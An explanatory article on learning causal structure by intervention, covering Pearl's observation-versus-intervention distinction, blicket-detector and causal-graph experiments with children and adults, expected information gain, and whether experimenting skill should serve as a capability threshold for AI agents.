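# Learning by Intervention as a Capability Threshold for Autonomous Agents

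## Seeing, doing and the idea of a capability threshold

Learning by intervention means finding out how a system works by changing part of it and watching what happens. A child who presses every button on a new toy does this, and so does a medical researcher who tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug. The alternative is observation, or recording what a system does without changing it. Astronomers have to study distant stars almost entirely this way.

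Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists studied the difference between seeing and doing long before it became a question about artificial intelligence. It matters for AI agents, programs that take long sequences of actions towards a goal, because they can encounter software, games or laboratory equipment that nothing in their training described. An agent that can work out how such a system behaves by experimenting does not need a manual. It is not obvious whether this skill is a separate ability or just general competence applied to another kind of task, and the answer affects how developers and regulators should judge the risk of an agent.

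### Two systems that look the same

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y. For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm. No arrow joins the barometer to the storm. Someone who only watches the needle can therefore predict bad weather very well, but pushing the needle down with a finger won't cause a storm.

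The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this difference a notation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when something outside the system sets X to x. To work out the second quantity from a graph, one deletes every arrow that points into X, fixes X at x, leaves the other mechanisms alone and lets the system run. For the barometer, P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm.

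Anyone who knows some physics can draw the barometer's graph in advance. A learner who has only the data faces a harder task. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) constructs two systems for this case. In both, X is 1 if a patient received a treatment and Y is 1 if the patient recovered. Two hidden factors, U₁ and U₂, are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

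In system A, X equals U₁ and Y equals U₂, so the treatment has no effect. In system B, a patient gets the treatment only when U₁ and U₂ match. The patient recovers whenever U₁ is 1. If U₁ is 0 and U₂ is 1, the patient recovers only if treated.

| U₁, U₂ | A left alone: X, Y | B left alone: X, Y | A with X set to 1: Y | B with X set to 1: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
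| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without intervention, both systems produce each combination of treatment and recovery in a quarter of cases. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is therefore 1/2 in both, and more patient records would not distinguish them. Treating everyone would, because P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is still 1/2 in A but 3/4 in B. The benefit does not appear in B's records because the only patients whom the treatment would rescue, those with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, never receive it without intervention.

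Observation can also make a harmful action look helpful. In another example from the same work, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Doctors in the example prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop that symptom. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

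Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any causal model there is another that agrees with it on every observational probability but disagrees about the effect of some intervention. Causes therefore can't be learned from observation alone, and the missing information has to come from an experiment (the learner's own or someone else's) or from prior knowledge. The proof concerns data with no added assumptions. A learner who already knows part of the causal graph, or who can assume that independences in the data are not coincidences, can often recover some of the graph's arrows from observation.

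### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. In plain words, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Saying that the moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if something moved the moon, whether or not anyone could ever move it.

The word "intervention" carries most of the weight here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that a change must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

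- The change alone fixes the value of X, and the usual causes of X no longer have any say.
- The change does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. Handing out pills fails this condition if patients recover because someone gave them a pill, whatever was in it.
- Nothing that brought the change about also affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the barometer needle fails here, since the needle will go on "predicting" storms.
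- The change leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through X.

A deliberate act is therefore not always an intervention. For example, a software agent that restarts a server only when traffic has already begun to drop will repeatedly see recovery follow the restart, but may learn nothing about what restarts do. An event that no person caused can also count as an intervention if it has the right causal history, which is why scientists speak of natural experiments.

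Critics have long complained that such definitions are circular, since to intervene on X is already to cause a change in X. Woodward accepts that the account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal. The defence is that finding out whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge of the intervention and of the other causes of Y, but not of the link from X to Y. That seems to be enough to explain how people can learn from experiments, but it also means that an agent must already know something about its own actions before it can learn much from them.

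### The blicket detector

Much of the evidence about learning by intervention comes from one toy, the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called "blickets", on it. In the usual version, the objects' appearance gives no clue to which ones are blickets. In *Causal Models and Cognitive Development* (2021), Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, recalls that she and the philosopher Clark Glymour wanted to find out whether children reason about causes in something like the way that causal graphs prescribe, so they needed a machine with unfamiliar causes. Gopnik and Sobel (2000) tested children aged two to four with the detector in *Detecting blickets*. The early experimenters demonstrated the machine themselves, and Gopnik remembers remarking that children, unlike computers, were constantly trying to grab the blocks.

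The machine follows a hidden rule, which is either disjunctive, so that any one blicket turns it on, or conjunctive, so that all the blickets must be placed on it together. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) gives everyday examples of both. Either an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm, while a microwave runs only if it is plugged in and the button is pressed.

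*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the procedure, in which the blickets are renamed "nexioms" so that adults could not draw on anything they had read about the original. The learner sees four objects on a screen, adds or removes any of them, presses a button to test the combination, and sees whether the machine turns on. The learner can run as many tests as they like before stopping. They are then asked whether each object is a nexiom and whether the rule is conjunctive or disjunctive. With sixteen possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, the learner starts with 32 candidate explanations.

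Conjunctive machines take more tests to work out. When a single object turns the machine on, the learner knows that object is a blicket. When A and B turn it on together, the cause could be A alone, B alone or the pair, and the learner needs further tests to find out which. Adults in the experiment by Samiei and colleagues ran an average of 9.6 tests under the conjunctive rule and 6.4 under the disjunctive one.

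Researchers have since varied almost every part of this procedure, which changes what a score means. Lucas and colleagues had the experimenter place every object while the participants watched. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let children explore freely but asked only which objects were blickets, because young children struggle to give a meaningful answer about rules. For agents built on language models, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an extended version with five objects and a limit of 75 steps, too few to try every combination. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes agents alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns and adds a rule under which either of two blickets works alone but not both together. One of these designs penalises an agent for stopping too early, while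 another doesn't let it stop early.

### The loop

Finding the blickets is only part of what an agent must do to cope with an unfamiliar system. The full process has six steps, and the toy is simple enough to illustrate each one.

1. Choose an intervention. A good choice is a combination of objects for which the surviving explanations predict different results; the usual yardstick is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that the learner should expect before running the test.
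2. Act. The learner puts those objects, and no others, on the machine.
3. See the result. The machine lights up or stays dark.
4. Revise the model. The learner drops the explanations that the result contradicts, or at least trusts them less.
5. Generalise. The learner carries something over to objects and machines it has not tested.
6. Use the model. The learner turns the machine on, or keeps it off, when there is a reason to.

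The learner revises a world model, a representation that lets an agent predict what will happen, including after actions it has not yet tried. Experimental world-model building is the whole loop, from choosing a test to using the result.

Generalisation is the easiest step to leave out of a test of causal learning, and Lucas and colleagues built their experiment around it. They first showed people a machine that clearly needed either two objects or just one to activate, then showed everyone the same ambiguous events with new objects. People who had learned an overhypothesis, a belief about what kind of causal rule to expect, should interpret those events differently depending on which machine they saw first, whereas memorising what each of the first three blocks did would not help them with the new objects.

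Knowledge gained by acting can also stay narrow in another way. Goddu and Gopnik (2024), in *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, describe a dog that has learned to bark to be let out. The dog's intervention works, but its knowledge is about its own bark. An adult human who shakes fruit from a branch also expects the fruit to fall if someone else or the wind shakes the branch. Goddu and Gopnik call the dog's knowledge first-personal and the adult's impersonal. An agent with only first-personal knowledge could score well on a test that rewards it for pressing the right buttons.

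### Capability thresholds, and three meanings of "distinct"

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the subject describes two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one benign. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, which are what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate these well for advanced AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. A typical one is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen.

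In the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. All three are things a model might do or help someone else do. The ability to learn by experiment is a different kind of capability because it could contribute to any of them. A separate threshold for it would be worth having only if it gave developers information that existing measurements miss, so the case for one depends largely on whether the ability is distinct. "Distinct" can mean at least three things here.

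They may mean that it needs data that observation cannot supply. Systems A and B show this mathematically, but needing different data doesn't imply needing a separate ability to reason about it. A model can get interventional data without running an experiment by reading the report of someone else's clinical trial, and one general reasoning ability might handle observational and interventional data equally well.

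They may instead mean that an agent can fail to learn by intervention even when it reasons well over given data. It might draw the right conclusion from a well-chosen set of tests but be unable to choose such a set itself. Checking this requires a yoked control, a participant who sees exactly the evidence that another participant generated but does not choose it. Scores from free exploration are not enough on their own. In the experiments by Samiei and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in all 24 disjunctive trials and 22 of 24 conjunctive ones, while DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in all 24 disjunctive trials but only 8 of the conjunctive ones. DeepSeek's drop could come from running poor tests or from misreading good ones, and the two cannot be told apart from the totals alone. Both models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

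Or they may mean that the ability improves on a different schedule from other abilities as models get larger, reason for longer or gain better memory. This meaning of a threshold matters most in practice. If skill at experimenting rises in step with scores in mathematics and coding, a developer who tracks those scores can anticipate it. If it arrives early, or lags for several generations of models and then jumps, the same developer will misjudge what an agent can do in an unfamiliar system. Proof that experiments supply unique data would not settle which will happen, because it doesn't show how quickly a particular learner gets better at running them.

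## Choosing an experiment and updating on the result

A learner can estimate how useful an experiment will be before running it. To do this, the learner needs a list of the explanations not yet ruled out, a probability for each, and the result each one predicts. Psychologists use this estimate as a standard for judging the tests that children and adults choose, and it applies equally well to tests chosen by a computer program.

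### Measuring a test in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If G is the set of explanations and P(g) is the probability of explanation g, the entropy is

H(G) = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

where the sum runs over all the explanations. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely explanations amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, four amount to 2 bits, and a learner who is certain has an entropy of zero.

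When test a gives result y, Bayes' rule assigns each explanation a new probability:

P(g | a, y) = P(y | a, g) P(g) / P(y | a)

An explanation gains probability if it made the result more likely than the learner expected overall, and drops out if it made the result impossible. The new probabilities have their own entropy, H(G | a, y), which is usually lower. Since the learner doesn't know the result in advance, the value of the test is an average over the possible results. This is the expected information gain:

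EIG(a) = H(G) − Σ P(y | a) H(G | a, y)

Meng (2022), in *Explaining for the Best Intervention*, gives the example of a guitarist who has forgotten how four effects pedals are connected but knows there are only three possible arrangements. Plugging into the delay pedal produces every effect in all three arrangements, so the test would not narrow them down. Plugging into the reverb pedal produces a different combination of sounds in each, so one try is enough to identify the arrangement.

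Suppose a learner using the blicket detector has four objects, A, B, C and D, and knows that exactly two are blickets but not whether the rule is disjunctive or conjunctive. Six possible pairs and two possible rules make 12 explanations. If all are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. A test with two possible results provides at most 1 bit of information on average, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than four tests.

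| Objects on the machine | Disjunctive explanations that predict a light | Conjunctive explanations that predict a light | Chance of a light | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Two | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Three | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Four | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 bits |

Placing one object on the machine would leave three explanations (1.58 bits) if it lights up and nine (3.17 bits) if it stays dark. Weighted by their probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, these average 2.77 bits, 0.81 less than the learner started with. Placing all four objects on the machine is the only sure way to start it, but the learner finds out nothing from that test.

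Now suppose that the blickets are A and C and the rule is conjunctive. A learner who picks a most informative test each time might proceed like this:

1. Test A and B. The machine stays dark. Six explanations survive: C and D under the disjunctive rule, and every pair except A and B under the conjunctive rule.
2. Test A, B and C, which three of the six survivors predict will work. The machine lights up, leaving A and C (conjunctive), B and C (conjunctive), and C and D (disjunctive).
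3. Test A and C. The machine lights up, which rules out B and C.
4. Test C alone. It would light the machine if the rule were disjunctive. It doesn't, so the answer is A and C together.

A learner who chooses this well never needs more than four tests in this example, whichever rule the machine follows. A learner who begins by testing the objects one at a time, which is natural, needs more under the conjunctive rule. If A and C were blickets under a disjunctive rule, A would light the machine, B would not, and C would, so three tests would be enough. Under the conjunctive rule, the machine stays dark in all three tests. The learner can then infer that the rule is conjunctive, because any two blickets must include at least one of A, B and C, but can't tell which of the six pairs is responsible. Finding the pair takes another two or three tests, for a total of five or six.

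If a learner instead started with all four objects and removed one at a time, conjunctive machines would be the quicker kind to solve. Adults in the experiment by Samiei and colleagues needed more tests on conjunctive machines, but this may therefore reflect how people like to explore as much as the logic of the rule. However, those participants did not know how many objects were causes.

### How many experiments a causal graph needs

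The number of possible causal graphs grows quickly when any variable might influence any other. Even without feedback loops, there are 25 for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five (Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink, 2015, *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*).

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to identify the right graph among N variables. In each experiment, the experimenter sets some variables at random, leaves the others alone, and gathers enough data to know exactly which variables are statistically independent of which. If the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough for more than two variables, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If the experimenter can randomise any number at once, the number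 of experiments falls to log₂ N, rounded down, plus one. For eight variables that means four experiments instead of seven, and for a thousand variables, ten instead of 999.

Testing many pairs of variables in parallel reduces the number of experiments needed. If the experimenter randomises X but not Y, and a link between them remains after accounting for all the other variables, there must be an arrow from X to Y. If no link remains, there may still be an arrow from Y to X, because randomising X cuts it. Randomising neither shows whether the two are connected but may not show the direction, and randomising both gives no information about the pair. With eight variables, the experimenter can first randomise four, which tests the direction of 16 of the 28 pairs. The second experiment randomises two variables from each half, and the third randomises one from each quarter. Together, these three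 experiments test the direction of every pair, and a fourth round without intervention shows which pairs are connected.

These are worst-case figures, and a learner who already knows part of the graph may need fewer experiments. But the proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases the experimenter sees, and it leaves out the effort of collecting enough data. These assumptions often fail in real software and laboratories. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that with hidden common causes the limits rise to N experiments if each changes a single variable, or 2 log₂ N if each can change many at once. For an AI agent, what it can change seems to matter as well as how it reasons, since an agent that can change only one setting at a time may need far more experiments than an equally clever agent that can change several.

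### What people choose to test

Young children can choose informative experiments when the system is simple. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, gave 60 preschoolers, aged about four and a half on average, a toy that lit up when certain beads touched it. A third of the children saw all four training beads light the toy, while the rest saw only two of the four light it. An experimenter then showed every child two new pairs of beads, one that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together. Both pairs lit the toy. The experimenter said "I wonder what makes the machine go?" and left the child to play for a minute.

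A child who has seen every bead work has little left to find out. If a child has seen only half of them work, and a new pair then works on the toy, the first bead, the second or both might be responsible. If these three possibilities are equally likely, the child has 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Trying each bead alone removes all of it, while putting the pair back on the toy removes none.

Nineteen of the 40 children with something to learn pulled the separable pair apart and tested each bead. Only one of the other 20 did. In a second experiment, 40 new children were given only the glued pair. Nine of the 20 who had seen some beads fail stood the pair on end, so that only one bead touched the toy, and then tried the other end. Only one of the 20 in the comparison group did this. Nobody had shown the children this trick, and the researchers had not thought of it until some children did it in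 pilot work.

Cook and colleagues also checked that the children with something to learn weren't just playing more adventurously. Both groups tried about the same number of different actions, but the children with something to learn were more likely to try the informative one. Still, about half of them did not do so within the minute. The study can't show whether the children who experimented already understood the value of isolating a cause or worked it out on the spot.

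People do less well when they have to tell whole causal graphs apart. They often fall back on the positive test strategy, which means choosing the experiment most likely to produce the effects that a favoured hypothesis predicts, even if rival hypotheses predict the same effects. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, turned this into a formula. For each candidate graph, take the share of its arrows that lie downstream of the variable to be switched on. The test's score is the highest share in any of the graphs:

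PTS(a) = max over g of (arrows downstream of a in g) / (all arrows in g)

For example, a computer chip might be wired as a chain, A → B → C, or so that A switches on both B and C directly. Switching on A tests every arrow in both diagrams and scores 1. If the wires never fail, though, all three components come on with either wiring, and the test yields no information. Switching on B scores only 1/2 but yields one bit of information, because C will come on only if the chip is a chain.

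Coenen and colleagues gave 105 adults 27 puzzles of this kind, with wires that worked 80% of the time. Participants could test as often as they liked, but each test reduced a possible bonus. They picked the right diagram 87% of the time, usually after one or two tests. Neither information gain nor positive testing alone could account for their first choices, but a weighted mixture could:

V(a) = θ · EIG(a) + (1 − θ) · PTS(a)

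Here θ is a person's weight on information gain, and a separate parameter allows for random choice. Many participants fell between the two pure strategies rather than splitting into two groups. Participants with a higher θ tended to be more accurate.

*Children's Causal Interventions Combine Discrimination and Confirmation* (Meng, Bramley and Xu, 2018) adapted the task for 39 children aged five to seven. In each of six puzzles, the children had three light bulbs with wires that never failed, two pictures of how the bulbs might be connected, and one chance to switch on a bulb. Only one of the bulbs was informative. The children's choices scored 0.39 for information gain, not reliably different from the 0.33 expected by chance, but 0.74 for positive testing, where chance was 0.55. Their average θ was 0.24. Meng later gave the same game to 29 adults, whose average was 0.77.

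The children also had trouble using the results. After an informative test, they picked the correct picture only 45% of the time, while adults did so 92% of the time. Many of the children who chose the wrong picture did so consistently, which suggests that they misunderstood how the pictures related to what the bulbs did. In a follow-up, Meng asked 59 other children to explain each choice of bulb before switching it on, and asked another 58 just to say which bulb they had chosen. Neither request changed which bulbs the children picked. But after informative tests, accuracy was 80% among those who explained their choices and 65% among those who only reported them, both well above the earlier group's 45%. This is some evidence that interpreting an experiment and choosing one can improve separately, although the earlier group was tested in a different study.

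Direct teaching did improve how children chose. Meng taught 7- to 11-year-olds that a bulb is helpful if it would make different things happen under the two pictures. The children then relied more on information gain, and the effect was larger in the 9- to 11-year-olds than in the younger children.

The change with age continues well past primary school. In *Causal intervention strategies change across adolescence*, Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2019) gave forty chip puzzles to 90 people aged 7 to 25, allowing one test per puzzle. The weight participants put on information gain rose through adolescence and then levelled off, while their choices became steadily less random across the whole age range. This fits the finding of McCormack, Bramley and colleagues (2016), in *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure*, that children's tests become more informative between the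 ages of five and eight.

Nussenbaum and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. Older participants' confidence matched the strength of the evidence more closely. Participants whose confidence matched it more closely also chose more discriminating tests, even after the researchers controlled for age. This suggests that judging evidence and seeking it are connected, perhaps because people who can't tell strong evidence from weak have little reason to look for strong evidence. The two may still be separate skills, as Meng's follow-up suggests.

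A similar trend appears when children ask questions instead of pressing buttons. In the game of twenty questions, asking "Is it a fruit?" can rule out many objects at once, whereas "Is it the apple?" usually rules out one. According to the review in *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?*, about 95% of preschoolers' questions and 83% of second graders' questions in one study asked about a single object. In other studies, 80% of fifth graders' questions were of the broader kind. So having to learn to read causal diagrams probably doesn't fully explain why children are slow to learn to choose good experiments.

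### When positive testing makes sense

A positive test is a poor choice when the rival explanations predict the same result. When they predict different results, the action that best demonstrates one explanation will usually distinguish it from the others. Positive testing also takes less work, because the learner can consider one explanation at a time instead of imagining every result under every explanation.

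In their first experiment, Coenen and colleagues calculated that an ideal reasoner who made one positive test per puzzle would choose the right diagram 85% of the time, against 92% for one who made the most informative test. With so small a difference, using positive tests to save effort seems reasonable. They then gave 122 new adults some harder puzzles first. For one group, positive testing would have yielded only 62% accuracy after one test, compared with 91% for the most informative test, while for the other group the figures were 93% and 95%. Both groups then worked on the same set of the original puzzles, and the first group relied more on information gain than the second. This suggests that positive testing was a default that people could drop, rather than the best they could do. In the longer journal version, *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (2015),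 the same researchers report that time pressure pushed people towards positive testing.

The strategy also suits a world in which each effect has few causes. Meng and colleagues use the example of a pollen that might cause an allergy. The positive test is to check whether people exposed to the pollen have the allergy. A researcher could instead check whether people without the allergy had been exposed, but if both the pollen and the allergy are rare, nearly all of these people will be irrelevant. Children who mostly encounter effects with few causes in daily life might reasonably use the same strategy in a laboratory puzzle where it works poorly.

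Rare causes don't always favour testing one suspect at a time, however. Meng notes that if one of twenty switches controls a light, a learner can find it in at most five rounds by flipping half of the switches together, then repeatedly halving the group that contains it. Testing the switches one at a time could take 19 rounds. The positive test is a good choice here only if the learner already has a strong suspect or can't flip several switches together.

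### Revising beliefs with a limited memory

Puzzles that allow only one test are of little use for studying how people combine results over time, so Bramley and colleagues gave 79 adults twelve tests on each of five systems. Each system had three circles that could light up. Before each test, participants could fix any of the circles on or off and leave the rest free. Links between circles worked 80% of the time, and circles sometimes lit up by themselves. Participants could draw arrows for the links they believed existed as they went along. At the end, they earned one point for each pair of circles they had right, up to 15 across the five systems.

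Participants scored 9.0 on average, compared with 5 for guessing. An ideal reasoner could have scored 13.1 with the same evidence, and 14.6 if it had also chosen the most informative tests. By this measure, participants lost about 1.5 points by choosing imperfect tests and about 4 by failing to draw the right conclusions from the results.

The most common mistake was to add a direct arrow from A to C when the circles formed a chain, A → B → C. Eighteen people did this, almost as many as the 20 who got the chain right. Switching A on while holding B off can rule out the extra arrow. Across this experiment and a follow-up with 60 people, only 7.4% of tests held one circle off while switching another on, compared with about 30% for a simulated learner that maximised information. People who used such tests were more likely to leave out the false arrow.

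To explain how people revised their beliefs, Bramley and colleagues added two departures from Bayes' rule. One is forgetting. Before each update, the model mixes the learner's current beliefs with a state of complete ignorance:

new P(g) ∝ P(y | a, g) × [(1 − f) P(g) + f / m]

Here m is the number of possible graphs, and f ranges from 0 (perfect memory) to 1 (nothing remembered). In the blicket example, the first test ruled out six of the 12 explanations. With f at 0.3, those six would together regain a 15% probability before the next test.

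The other departure is conservatism. When the learner draws arrows, the model multiplies by some factor the probability of every graph that agrees with the arrows already drawn, then rescales the probabilities. This can make up for forgetting, because someone who no longer remembers why they drew an arrow from A to B can still assume that they had a reason.

In the model that best described successful participants, learners choose tests to maximise information, forget much of the earlier evidence and are reluctant to change arrows they have already drawn. Maximising information fitted participants better than maximising the expected score or the chance of being completely right. The three goals often led to different tests, but in simulations their final scores were all between 14.1 and 14.6. Planning two tests ahead instead of one hardly changed the scores either. Choosing the best next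 test therefore seems good enough for systems this small, even though it is not always the best long-term plan.

Direct evidence that memory was the main limit on performance is weaker. In the follow-up, half the participants could see a record of all their past tests. They scored 12.1, against 11.1 for those without the record, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had a help button, which the original participants lacked, and both scored higher than the original participants, so confusion about the task probably caused some of the low scores in the first experiment. The record may have helped more than the scores show, since many people were already close to full marks and those with the record finished about six minutes sooner.

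People may also save effort by considering fewer graphs. Meng describes research in which learners revise their current hypothesis one arrow at a time instead of weighing every possible structure. With five variables, a full comparison covers 29,281 graphs, while reconsidering the link between two variables means comparing only three options: no arrow, or an arrow in either direction. But the learner may settle on a graph that no single change improves, even though a very different graph fits the evidence better.

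## What acting adds to watching

People usually learn more about a system by experimenting on it than by watching it. One likely reason is that experiments produce better data, since some causal relationships can't be detected by observation alone. But people who choose the experiments might also learn more than a bystander who sees the same results. This distinction matters for AI agents because an agent could get good data from anyone's experiments, but it would get any benefit from choosing them only by running its own.

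### Better data and better timing

Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, studied how people learn causal structure by observing and by intervening. Adults did better when they could intervene, and they tended to choose interventions for which their hypotheses made sharply different predictions. The people who intervened also saw more informative data, so the study doesn't show whether they did better because of the data or because of the act of intervening.

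Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, investigated why people learn causal structure better by intervening than by observing. Participants either observed or intervened on a chain of causes that did not always produce their effects, then picked the causal graph most likely to have produced the data. Those who intervened picked the right graph more often. Two further experiments ruled out the explanation that they had more information. A fourth supported the explanation that people who act on a system can assume that whatever changes next is probably a result of their action.

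Someone who flips a switch and then sees a lamp come on and a fan start has good reason to think that the switch controls both. Someone who only reads afterwards that all three were on doesn't know which came first. Inferring causes from the order of events requires no reasoning about probabilities, but it can mislead. If the fan takes an hour to start, people may think that whatever they did last started it.

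Toddlers' own actions suggest that they know causes come before effects, as Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum (2023) report in *One- and two-year-olds' causal interventions reveal a grasp of the temporal priority*. *Intervening in time* (2019) argues that intervention and timing are inseparable in human thinking, although researchers have mostly studied them separately.

A bystander who watches someone else flip the switch also sees the lamp come on afterwards, so a learner can get useful information from the timing without choosing the action.

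### Two people, one set of tests

A yoked control, in which one learner watches the tests another chose, can show whether choosing helps. Sobel and Kushnir (2006) used this method with 34 undergraduates, who solved puzzles about which of four coloured lights turned on others. The connections worked 80% of the time. Half of the students pressed buttons to turn on lights, and could put a bucket over any light to take it out of the system. Each of the others watched an animated scientist repeat the tests that one of these students had run. Everyone could take notes. The students who chose their tests judged all 12 possible connections correctly in 54% of puzzles, compared with 29% for those who watched.

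Physically pressing the buttons does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, with 48 students, half had to press the buttons the computer named, in an order taken from another participant. They solved 20% of the puzzles, while students who made their own choices solved 49%.

A third experiment suggests how choosing the tests might help. In it, 24 students watched 40 tests that the researchers had designed. For some puzzles the tests came in a sensible order, starting with each light alone and then using the bucket to separate direct connections from indirect ones. For others, the same tests came in a random order. Students solved 85% of the ordered puzzles and 60% of the scrambled ones. People who choose a test already have a question in mind when they see the result, and a watcher may get some of the same benefit if the tests follow a recognisable line of reasoning. But an orderly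 sequence is also easier to remember, which might account for part of the improvement.

Lagnado and Sloman, however, found no difference between people who chose their interventions and people who followed instructions. Their task may have been too hard to reveal one, since both groups were right less than 20% of the time.

In yoked designs, watchers could also do worse on average even if choosing tests had no benefit of its own, because people who run their own tests can stop when they understand the system. A quick learner who stops early may leave a slower watcher with too little evidence, while a quick watcher gains little from a slow learner's extra tests. This bias probably doesn't explain much of Sobel and Kushnir's result, because everyone who chose had to turn on lights at least 25 times, and the number of tests was unrelated to accuracy.

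### Children who watch and children who choose

Young children can learn a lot from tests that someone else has chosen. In *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007) showed preschoolers a toy with a switch and two gears that spun together when the switch was on. Gear A might drive gear B, B might drive A, the switch might drive each gear separately, or each gear might need the other to spin.

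An experimenter removed each gear in turn and switched the toy on. If gear B stays still without gear A, but A spins without B, A must be driving B. The children chose from three pictures of how the toy might work. In each of three groups, between 55% and 60% of the children got both puzzles right, whereas guessing would give 11%.

Sixteen other children saw the same movements but could not see the switch, so they could not tell whether a gear had stopped because its partner was missing or because the power was off. They did no better than chance. The successful children must therefore have used what the experimenter did, as well as how the gears moved.

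Schulz and colleagues also let children play with such a toy, and concluded that free play can produce the evidence needed to learn how it works. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure*, McCormack and colleagues find that experiment less convincing, because some children did not run the right tests, and even those who did failed to recognise when one gear was driving the other.

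Their own toy was a box with three shapes that could spin. Spinning A made B and C spin at the same moment, and children had to find out whether A drove both directly or drove one through the other. They could hold any shape still with a stop sign. In the first experiment, 77 children aged five to eight chose their own tests, usually 12 for each box. In the second, 140 other children each received the tests that one child in the first had chosen. Half carried out the tests as instructed, and the rest watched the experimenter do them.

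When the shapes formed a chain, 56% of the children who chose their own tests identified it, compared with 49% of those who followed instructions and 46% of those who watched. Guessing would give 33%. When A drove both other shapes directly, the figures were 76%, 80% and 66%, but these are less informative because children tend to assume things that move together share a cause. None of the differences was statistically significant. With 70 children in each comparison group, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point gap on the chains, though it would probably have detected a gap as large as the one Sobel and Kushnir found in adults.

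Choosing may also have drawbacks for young children that cancel out its benefits. McCormack and colleagues suggest that deciding on a test and carrying it out takes mental effort that a watcher can devote to the results. The children also didn't always choose useful tests. The youngest group's favourite was to spin A, which set everything moving but did not distinguish between the possible explanations.

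The one difference between choosing and receiving tests was that test quality predicted success only among children who chose their tests. Those who ran more informative tests were more likely to identify the chain. Sobel and Kushnir saw a similar pattern in adults. Both teams suggest that people learn differently when a test addresses their own hypothesis.

A simpler explanation is that able learners both choose good tests and interpret results well. Test quality would then correlate with accuracy without causing it. The correlation would disappear when a child received someone else's tests, because the quality of those tests would reflect the other child's ability. The receiving children also didn't need especially good tests, since every set contained enough information to identify the right structure. The pattern therefore doesn't show that choosing tests helps, and a single general ability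 could explain both skills.

### Proposing one test and seeing the result of another

Samiei and colleagues added a condition meant to separate planning a test from learning its result. They divided 306 adults into three groups of 102 and assigned half of each group to a conjunctive machine and half to a disjunctive one. Active explorers chose their tests and saw what happened. Each observer watched one explorer's tests and their results. Proposers chose tests but received the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own.

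On the conjunctive machines, 69% of explorers identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. Explorers also identified the rule most often, at 82%, compared with 69% of observers and 57% of proposers. Scores were generally higher on disjunctive machines, and explorers again did best.

The gap between explorers and observers is good evidence that adults can benefit from control over their tests. It also suggests that earlier studies, in which people only watched, made adults look worse at conjunctive rules than they are. But explorers decided when to stop as well as what to test. Those who fully solved the conjunctive machine ran 11.2 tests on average, compared with 9.6 for all explorers, which implies that those who failed ran only about six. Some people seem to have failed because they stopped too soon, and an observer paired with one of them could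 not ask for more evidence.

The proposers' results are harder to interpret because the procedure may simply have given the proposers false information. Samiei and colleagues instead conclude that planning tests is not enough and that learners need to see the results of the tests they choose.

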